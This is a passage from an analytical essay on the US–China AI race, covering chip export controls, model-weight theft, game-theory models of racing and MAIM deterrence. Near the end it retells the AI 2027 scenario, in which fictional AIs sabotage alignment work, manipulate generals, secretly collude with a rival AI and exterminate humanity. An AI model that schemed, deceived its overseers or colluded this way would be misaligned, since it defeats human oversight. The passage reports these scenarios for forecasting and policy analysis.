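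Distillation also requires access to the leader's model. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that companies will release few new models during takeoff because they will prefer to spend their compute on research. Chinese companies would then have little new to distil. Without theft, the lag might grow from about six months towards the 13 months that compute alone implies, at a time when each month of lag matters more.

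China's other supposed advantages probably matter less. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn that electricity into AI research without chips. Qian makes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, where she considers advanced chips and memory the real constraint. She extends the argument to data and talent. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

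### Export controls and Chinese chips

American export controls are the main reason for the shortage. In December 2024 Washington extended its 2022 controls on AI chips to the fast memory those chips need, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The Trump administration then loosened policy. In 2025 it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on AI exports worldwide, without replacing it. In January 2026 it approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, although Beijing told its companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers.

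Chinese companies found other sources of chips. According to 80,000 Hours, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the legal limits. Smugglers mislabelled better chips. Most of all, companies rented chips in foreign data centres, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

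On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this. Under its new rule, described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies computing power above a set limit. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers most shipments to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore.

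The rule may already be having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of chips, and that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, as American companies are also making distillation harder. In the formula above, an increase from six and a half months to nine means losing a little over a third of effective compute. That is plausible if Washington enforces the rule consistently, but its record over the past two years is a reason to doubt that it will.

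China can't replace these chips quickly. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Chinese factories are therefore unlikely to matter much if takeoff comes in 2027, but they could matter a lot if it starts in the 2030s or takes ten years.

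### Theft and security levels

Stealing a model's weights could close the gap in a day, because the weights are just a large file. Those of Kimi K3, one of the biggest open models, take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could also steal the training recipe, meaning the methods and settings a company used, but would then need months and a lot of chips to train a model with it. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights.

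AI Futures Project describes a company's defences with a five-level scale from RAND:

| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has reached security level 3 (SL3) by mid-2026. In August, AI Futures Project doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached SL3, because neither was secure against its own AI agents, though it thought their model weights might be better protected. Even SL3 would not be enough against a Chinese government that badly wanted an American model, because it would mount the kind of operation that only SL5 is meant to stop.

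A scenario writer can treat theft as a monthly risk. If China has a 5% chance of success each month, it has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once during a ten-month takeoff. Both numbers are invented, but a writer who leaves theft out of a scenario is assuming a risk of zero and should defend that assumption.

### Converting months into ability

A forecaster can convert a lag in months into a gap in ability. If "ordinary progress" means progress at the pace before AI sped up research, then:

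gap in months of ordinary progress = lag × leader's speed

If overall progress, not just algorithmic progress, runs at ten times its normal speed, a six-month lag equals five years of ordinary progress. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old pace, a company six months behind Anthropic already trails by a year of ordinary progress.

Published lags can be misleading when the pace of progress changes. An 8-point ECI gap takes about seven months to cross at 14 points a year, but only about three and a half at 28. China's lag in months could therefore halve without its models getting any closer to America's.

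The gap grows to 60 months gradually. Suppose the leader suddenly speeds up to ten times normal speed while its rival, six months behind, continues at normal speed. After three months, the leader has made 30 months of progress and the rival three, so the gap has grown from six months to 33. It reaches 60 after six months, when the rival gets to the point where the leader sped up.

What happens next depends on chips. In Greenblatt's formula, which multiplies labour and compute, a country with a quarter of the chips makes progress a quarter as fast once AI does all the research, because chips limit both the number of AI researchers and their experiments. A quarter might be about right if China pooled its chips in one project while four American companies split 16 times as many evenly. The rival would then work at 2.5 times normal speed. The last column of this table shows what changes if it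 steals the leader's weights after three months:

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap without theft | Gap with theft after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 33 months | 0 |
| 6 | 60 months | 22.5 months |
| 9 | 82.5 months | 45 months |

Theft erases almost three years of advantage, but the gap starts growing again immediately because the rival still has fewer chips. Three months after the theft, the gap is nearly four times as large as it was at the start. The rival would have to keep stealing to stay level. Distillation has a similar but smaller effect, because the copy is usually worse than the original.

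Besides the lag, a scenario therefore has to specify each side's speed, how many chips each can put into a single project, and when the follower last copied the leader.

### Whether a small lead is decisive

Astral Codex Ten argues that a short lead could be decisive. In *AI 2027*, the best open models are a year or two behind the leading companies, but the takeoff takes only a year or two. By the time the leaders have superintelligence, the open models are only somewhat better than those of 2025, so they can't act as a check on it. The essay compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly and argues that a country with a three-month lead could have a strong incentive to use it immediately, while its rival could have an equally strong incentive to prevent that. Segal also expects that self-improving AI could widen the gap between leaders and followers.

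The argument depends on takeoff speeding up as it goes. The growth law for software from the previous section shows how much. Take the three cases in which the first doubling lasts three months, and suppose the rival follows the same path six months later, without copying anything. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the rival's position is as follows:

| Time the leader takes for ten doublings | Doublings the rival is behind | Leader's software advantage |
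|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6.7 | About 100 times |
| 30 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 50 months | 0.8 | 1.7 times |

A 100-fold advantage might well be decisive, but a 1.7-fold advantage probably wouldn't be, and the rival could make up for it with more chips. In the slowest case, the rival is closer at the end than at the beginning, when a six-month lead equaled nearly two doublings. People who disagree about whether a small lead matters may therefore be disagreeing about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

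A huge lead in AI software doesn't immediately give a country a lead in weapons or factories. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 but didn't use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges this restraint but suggests that a superintelligence might offer bloodless ways to overthrow a rival government, which would make restraint less likely. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, was sceptical, however, of the *AI 2027* team's forecast that superintelligence could transform industry within about a year. If the transformation takes several years instead, a rival has more time to steal the model or build its own.

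The length of the lead also limits how much the leader can slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them. He wants tighter export controls and less distillation to lengthen the lead. Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer.

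## Modelling whether states race, agree or attack

Once a forecaster has set the lag and each side's supply of chips, the rest of the scenario depends on what the two governments do. Each can race, hold back in the hope that the other will too, or attack the other's AI projects. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which option serves a government's interests under stated assumptions. The best choice depends heavily on what the government believes about AI, which game theory can't determine.

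### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.6 therefore adds 0.4 to its score, but creates a 40% chance of disaster if it wins.

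A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. This is easiest to work out when everyone knows everyone's skill. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore afford this much safety before the second team finds it worthwhile to undercut:

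s = Δ ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster in a few cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
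| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The scales are arbitrary, so only comparisons between results are meaningful. Disaster becomes less likely when skill matters more than cutting corners, and when the teams dislike each other less. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how good any team is, including itself. Each precaution a team drops then improves its chance of winning only slightly. If a team knows that a rival is close behind, it may lose the race by keeping a precaution.

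A later model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies this. In the model, rivals cut corners when they learn that they are close, but compete less when they learn that they are far apart. News such as METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace could have either effect on Beijing. Which effect it has depends partly on how fast Beijing expects takeoff to be, since that determines how much its lag matters.

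### A game between two states

A simpler game with invented numbers shows how beliefs about risk affect whether states race. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, or both race and avoid catastrophe, each gets 50. If only one races and avoids catastrophe, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. A catastrophe gives both −100, whoever caused it.

Suppose both governments think the risk of catastrophe is 10% if one of them races and 30% if both do. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If both race, each can expect 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. The table gives one state's expected result for these risks and two higher pairs:

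| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | This state's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | Hold back | 50 | −10 |
| 10% | 30% | Race | 80 | 5 |
| 40% | 50% | Hold back | 50 | −40 |
| 40% | 50% | Race | 20 | −25 |
| 40% | 70% | Hold back | 50 | −40 |
| 40% | 70% | Race | 20 | −55 |

At 10% and 30%, the states face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both held back. Each state has little reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because either would gain by breaking it.

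At 40% and 50%, a state does best to hold back if its rival does, but to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each state will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. At 40% and 70%, a second racer adds so much risk that a state should hold back even if its rival races.

With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma ends only once both governments put the risk of racing alone above 25%. If Beijing puts the risks at 40% and 50% while Washington puts them at 10% and 30%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing will expect this and race too, although it thinks the likely result is terrible.

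How much a state must trust the other before holding back also varies. At 40% and 50%, it should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do the same. At 30% and 40%, that likelihood must be more than two-thirds.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same switch in a more general game for RAND. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of coming second, and c the expected harm to everyone if either country rushes. Let x be a cautious country's chance of coming first against a rival that rushes. Rushing against a cautious rival pays if:

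(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is 30%, the temptation to rush is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If a credible promise to share the benefits raised B, the value of coming second, to 60, the temptation would halve to 8.

In another version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until then. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far away, because the countries can expect those earnings for longer and so have more to lose by ending it. An agreement should therefore be harder to reach as the forecast dates for automating AI research get closer. The result assumes that two cautious countries earn more before AGI arrives than two racing ones, which is doubtful while AI companies' sales depend on having the best model.

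A two-player model may include too few players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Few of those projects could afford to compete today, but several American companies can, and the United States would count as "holding back" only if its government restrained all of them.

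Real people also respond to more than expected values. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't fully explain their choices, which also depended on what their opponent did, their own early choices and the fear of falling behind. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, whereas a careful country would also suffer in a catastrophe that its rival caused.

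### A bigger prize brings a bigger risk

In the two-state game, a forecaster can set the value of winning and the risk of catastrophe separately. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two increase together.

They start from the case for an American crash programme, which assumes that the first country with superintelligence gains a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence. That advantage would probably have to come from an extremely fast jump in ability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. But such a jump leaves very little time to work out how to control the AI. An AI that could defeat any great power's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to the country that built it, if that country lost control. Anyone who expects such an enormous advantage should therefore also expect an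 unusually high risk, which makes the game more like a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman describe two more dangers. Rivals who believe the project would bring a decisive advantage have a reason to attack before it is finished. The few people who control a superintelligence could also use it to seize power at home, which undermines the argument that America must win to protect democracy.

This argument is a strong reply to people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. It is weaker against someone who expects a gradual takeoff and wants to stay ahead for economic reasons, and Katzke and Futerman don't claim otherwise.

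Even governments that accept the argument might race out of fear. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. It builds the AI because that is the smaller risk to the US, even though losing control would endanger all of humanity.

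Scoring defeat at −100 instead of 0 adds the same fear to the two-state game. At risks of 40% and 50%, restraint is still the best reply to restraint, but each state must be more than 71% confident that the other will hold back, up from 33%. Few governments are that confident in a rival without inspecting it.

Katzke and Futerman think inspection could work. Arms treaties tend to fail when inspectors can't confirm compliance without also learning military secrets. This is less of a problem if the banned technology is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and the economy doesn't yet depend on it. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both conditions.

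That seems too optimistic now. The companies closest to automating AI research also sell AI to the public, and they can switch chips from serving customers to research. An inspector would have to tell the two uses apart inside a company full of trade secrets.

### Threatening sabotage

A government that can't trust its rival could threaten to wreck the rival's project instead. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would allow a rival to build superintelligence alone, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. The threatened state could respond with anything from hacking a training run to bombing data centres. Expecting this,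 the rival would not try to gain dominance.

MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM stops a project before it succeeds. The saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

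Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, helpfully breaks the prediction into three claims, with his own probability for each, given the ones before it:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
- China will then attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months (60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

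Multiplying these gives about 25%. The first two claims together have a 42% chance of being true, which leaves a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to end in a major war. The 25% estimate falls to 15% if each of Delaney's probabilities is ten points too high, and rises to 39% if each is ten points too low.

Several critics doubt that the threat is believable. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), written for RAND, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, so each would watch the other with growing paranoia and might attack by mistake. Mazarr later restated the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to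 Superintelligence*.

Others object that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a dangerous level of AI research, unlike a nuclear attack, isn't obvious. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also treats a clearly communicated red line as a basic condition of deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably observe each other's progress.

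Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that vague threats can deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be.

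METR's study of Anthropic gives some support to the critics. The company's progress roughly doubled in speed while people still directed the research, so it could approach full automation without passing an obvious threshold. Public test scores didn't clearly show the change. Chinese intelligence may have known more than the public, but a government would want better evidence than that before bombing a nuclear-armed state.

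Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and talks to make the red lines clearer over time. Their most stable version of MAIM therefore looks a lot like the agreement that Katzke and Futerman want, with sabotage as the penalty for cheating. The two sides disagree mainly about how to reach such an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will accept inspections only once they fear sabotage, while Mazarr thinks that fear would make them more secretive and more likely to fight.

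*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives Mazarr some reason to worry. In Root's first game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding AI-built "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment.

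The dispute affects what governments should build. MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable, and Delaney notes that its supporters might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity because such security would hide projects from rivals. Mazarr recommends dispersing and hardening data centres so that an attack would achieve little, along with mutual promises not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise prefer resilience to winning the race or slowing it down.

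Scenarios can also include sabotage that stops well short of war. Cyberattacks that delayed the leader by six months just before takeoff would erase a six-month lead. The attacker would gain about as much as it would from stealing the leader's model, without needing scarce chips to run a stolen model.

### Whether the leader would attack

MAIM mostly concerns attacks by a country that fears being left behind. RAND's research on preventive war suggests that the leader may be more dangerous. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but more likely when a country wants to keep its monopoly on AGI than when a country wants to prevent a rival's monopoly.

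An intuitive reason for this is that a country attacking to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, against an enemy that can hit back, whereas a country that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, and the AGI may make attacking easier.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four factors that matter most in RAND's final version: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially one that comes quickly and lasts. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warns that advisers who help officials understand how powerful AI could become may also make them more willing to attack.

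In the two-state game, by contrast, learning how dangerous AI could be makes officials more willing to cooperate. The same briefing might therefore make both an agreement and an attack more likely, so a forecaster who expects governments to "wake up" to superintelligence should raise the chances of both and lower the chance that governments carry on as before.

RAND's low estimate of war and Delaney's 42% are compatible, because his figure includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which countries already use against each other without going to war. Bombing data centres is a much bigger step, and Delaney lists its strangeness as a reason to doubt that China would do it. But the idea became less strange in 2026. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain that March, though it was already at war and neither country has nuclear weapons. Later in the year, Jacob Stokes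 of CNAS urged the US government to study strikes on Chinese data centres as an option if China were about to reach AGI first.

Experts also disagree about when the danger is greatest, so a writer who puts the crisis at the moment of superintelligence is taking a side. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, presents differing views on whether the danger lies mainly in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself.

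### Evidence from role-playing games

No government has faced this decision, so forecasters have asked people to act it out. Katzke and Futerman cite *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), in which Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe four years and 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing workshop for current and future decision-makers. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

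The roughly 25 games that AI Futures Project ran before *AI 2027* had similar results, with cyberattacks in every game and a world war in a few. The two exercises were designed separately and both point to cyberattacks as an early move, which makes that finding somewhat more credible.

The games are still weak evidence of how likely each outcome is. The organisers choose the starting point and the rules, which can strongly affect the result. AI Futures Project's game opens after China has stolen an American model, so it can't show how likely the theft is. The Intelligence Rising findings rest on what facilitators noticed across many sessions, with no control group. Players also know that the game is about AI risk, have a few hours to decide, and face no real danger if they start a war.

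Even if the games were perfectly realistic, 25 of them would give only a rough estimate of the risk of a world war. If one broke out in three of the 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. Running more games would narrow that range, but it wouldn't bring the players' decisions any closer to those of Xi Jinping's advisers.

The games turn up moves that a writer has overlooked, and they can also show that a plan fails even when the players want it to succeed.

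### Whether China is racing

All these models treat China as a country that is racing or wants to. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026). He argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is in an all-out race to superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help start one.

A fair amount of evidence supports his view. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Chinese experts don't seem to expect a moment of decisive defeat. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence.

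Beijing's behaviour mostly fits this. It told companies to hold off buying the H200, whereas a government that expected superintelligence within two years would surely have bought every chip it could. It also had not nationalised AI research by August, though it does in *AI 2027*.

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leading American companies, partly by copying American models and renting chips abroad. They may only want good products, but their progress means that Beijing could join a race later without starting from nothing.

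Official Chinese views may also be changing. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's main theory journal published a warning about an intelligence explosion. The warning is ambiguous evidence about Beijing's aims, because fear of superintelligence could lead China either to race or to seek an agreement.

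The two-state game therefore depends on whether China would hold back if the United States did, not just on whether China is racing today. American policy influences that choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes the other side more likely to race. If so, an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese race it was meant to answer, and that race would then seem to justify the programme.

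China's aims hardly affect the decision for people who think the risk of catastrophe is low, because at a 10% or 30% risk, racing is better even if China is certain to hold back. But the game leaves out a third option, developing AI slowly while staying ahead of a rival that isn't trying to catch up. Sullivan and Feldman's World Two allows for this option, which may be the best one available to Washington if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right.

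At 40% and 50%, China's aims matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China would hold back if the United States did. An American government that scores defeat at 0 should then hold back, because it needs only a 33% chance. One that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe needs a 71% chance, so it should race. Two American officials could agree about China and the dangers of AI and still disagree about racing because one is more afraid of losing.

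## Writing the branches: how rivalry changes the outcome

In *AI 2027*, a committee of ten executives and government officials chooses between racing and holding back. In October 2027, they vote on whether OpenBrain should keep using its best AI, which may be working against the company.

### The road to the vote in *AI 2027*

China begins the story about six months behind and short of chips. In mid-2026 its leaders start to pool their companies' researchers, data and chips in a collective led by DeepCent, and build it a heavily guarded data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027 DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI compute, but that is only 10% of the world's total. OpenBrain has 20%, and American companies together have 70%.

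In AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress, in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's login to access about 25 servers and copy about 4% of the model from each, finishing in under two hours. The US president orders cyberattacks in retaliation, but they do little damage because DeepCent has disconnected its data centre from outside networks.

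By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. But its AIs speed up algorithmic progress tenfold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain, so the gap will probably grow again. China's leaders therefore want an arms control treaty, while American officials would rather extend their lead.

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. Probes that look for particular thoughts inside the model suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover. But the probes also raise false alarms, and each finding could have an innocent explanation.

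The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 while it investigates. The company's leaders are interested but worry that a pause would give China the lead. Then somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up the committee.

### What the two months decide

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, a difference of two members. DeepCent is two months behind in both endings and the evidence against Agent-4 is the same, so the lag alone doesn't determine the vote. In the slowdown ending, public anger and the members' own fears sway the vote.

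A pause is riskier when OpenBrain's lead is smaller. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain needs about three months to replace Agent-4 with a model its researchers can understand and trust. A six-month lead, like the one it had in 2026, might have covered the delay. Better security would have made the committee's choice much easier, so the February theft matters as much as the vote, although the story doesn't branch there.

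A longer lead might not have led to a pause, though. In the branch where the race continues, DeepCent is three months behind by November, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning. A month earlier, they had argued that they might lose. A writer who uses the size of the lead to explain such a decision should say how long a lead would be enough for these people to stop.

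### The two endings

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 is extremely good at office politics and soon advises much of the US government. In 2028 it persuades American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while in Beijing, China's AIs make the same argument about the United States. Both countries let their AIs build robot factories and new armies.

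In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. The treaty is really a bargain between two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Rivalry matters at least as much after the vote as before it, because fear of China persuades people to give Agent-5 weapons and factories.

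If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain stops Agent-4's copies from sharing thoughts directly, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions the copies separately. Their answers contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead.

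America regains its lead by February 2028 because it has more chips than China. The president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, about five times China's share. By February, OpenBrain's cyberattacks are also slowing DeepCent by 40%. If China had had as many chips as America, America could have lost the race because of the same vote.

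OpenBrain faces another decision in April 2028. It now has a superintelligence, Safer-4, and some of its researchers beg for more time to check that the model is aligned. OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

In July the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it cares nothing for China, and offers to betray the country in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 reports this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 gives Beijing a cover story. The two governments sign a treaty that again replaces both AIs with a jointly designed Consensus-1. Around 2030 the AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government. The story leaves open whether the committee that controls the American AI then gives up its power or keeps it indefinitely.

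Both endings depend on the rival AIs trusting a successor they build together. *AI 2027 Response* gives a reason to doubt that they would. An AI's values may be too closely tied to its design to transfer easily to another AI, so the rivals might prefer to fight or gamble on which of them survives. If this is right, a war between the two countries' AIs is more likely than either ending suggests.

### Plan A

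The 2029 agreement in *AI 2040*'s Plan A is meant to spare governments such a choice. Without it, AI would have fully automated AI research a year later. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains why both sides agree to it. The American president has realised that AI is out of control but can't slow it down alone without letting China catch up. China also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind, it would be content with a tie.

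Neither side trusts the other, so the agreement starts with advanced AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can control new supplies. They trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can monitor what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

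The plan assumes that each side hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous AI it can. If research speed were proportional to the number of chips, a takeoff that takes ten months with all of a country's chips would take about 55 years with 1.5% of them. But a secret project could also learn from other people's research, and AI Futures Project estimates that it would take somewhat over ten years. This is one reason the plan doesn't delay superintelligence longer.

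The estimate depends heavily on how many chips the inspectors find. If they missed 5%, a secret project would have over three times as many chips, and the estimate might fall from ten years to three. A new algorithm could have a similar effect. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one commenter asks what would happen if the secret project developed a far more efficient, brain-like design. Another replies that such sudden improvements have been rare at low levels of compute. That is reassuring only if AIs doing the research don't make them more common.

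The agreement also requires companies to publish all their AI research. In *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast*, Buteau calls this the strangest and most important part of the plan. If nobody can keep a breakthrough secret, companies gain less by racing to make one. Dozens of companies can catch up, and outsiders can see when someone tries something dangerous. But secret projects can read the research too, so Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress and get more of its AI improvement from extra compute.

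Finally, each country puts its big data centres where the other can destroy them. AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Either government would risk losing its own AI industry if it broke the agreement or attacked first. Plan A creates this vulnerability deliberately, whereas MAIM relies on data centres already being vulnerable.

In the early 2030s, the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Guards, monitoring and AIs from other companies keep these systems under control while they work on alignment. Around 2040, people become confident that the AIs are aligned and give them control over nuclear weapons and other matters of ultimate power. Superintelligence follows soon after.

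This takeoff is slow only compared with other takeoffs. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

### The alternatives to Plan A

*AI 2040* contrasts Plan A with four other plans, which AI Futures Project considers the main ways the United States could respond, or fail to respond. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, had already used the letters A to D in 2025 for plans that require progressively less political will. Roughly, the alternatives are:

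- **Plan B:** The US government tries to lengthen America's lead over China, then uses the extra time for safety work.
- **Plan C:** The leading company uses its own lead for safety work, with little government involvement.
- **Plan D:** The leading company mostly presses on, and a few worried employees do what they can.
- **Plan S:** Governments stop the development of more advanced AI, ideally for decades.

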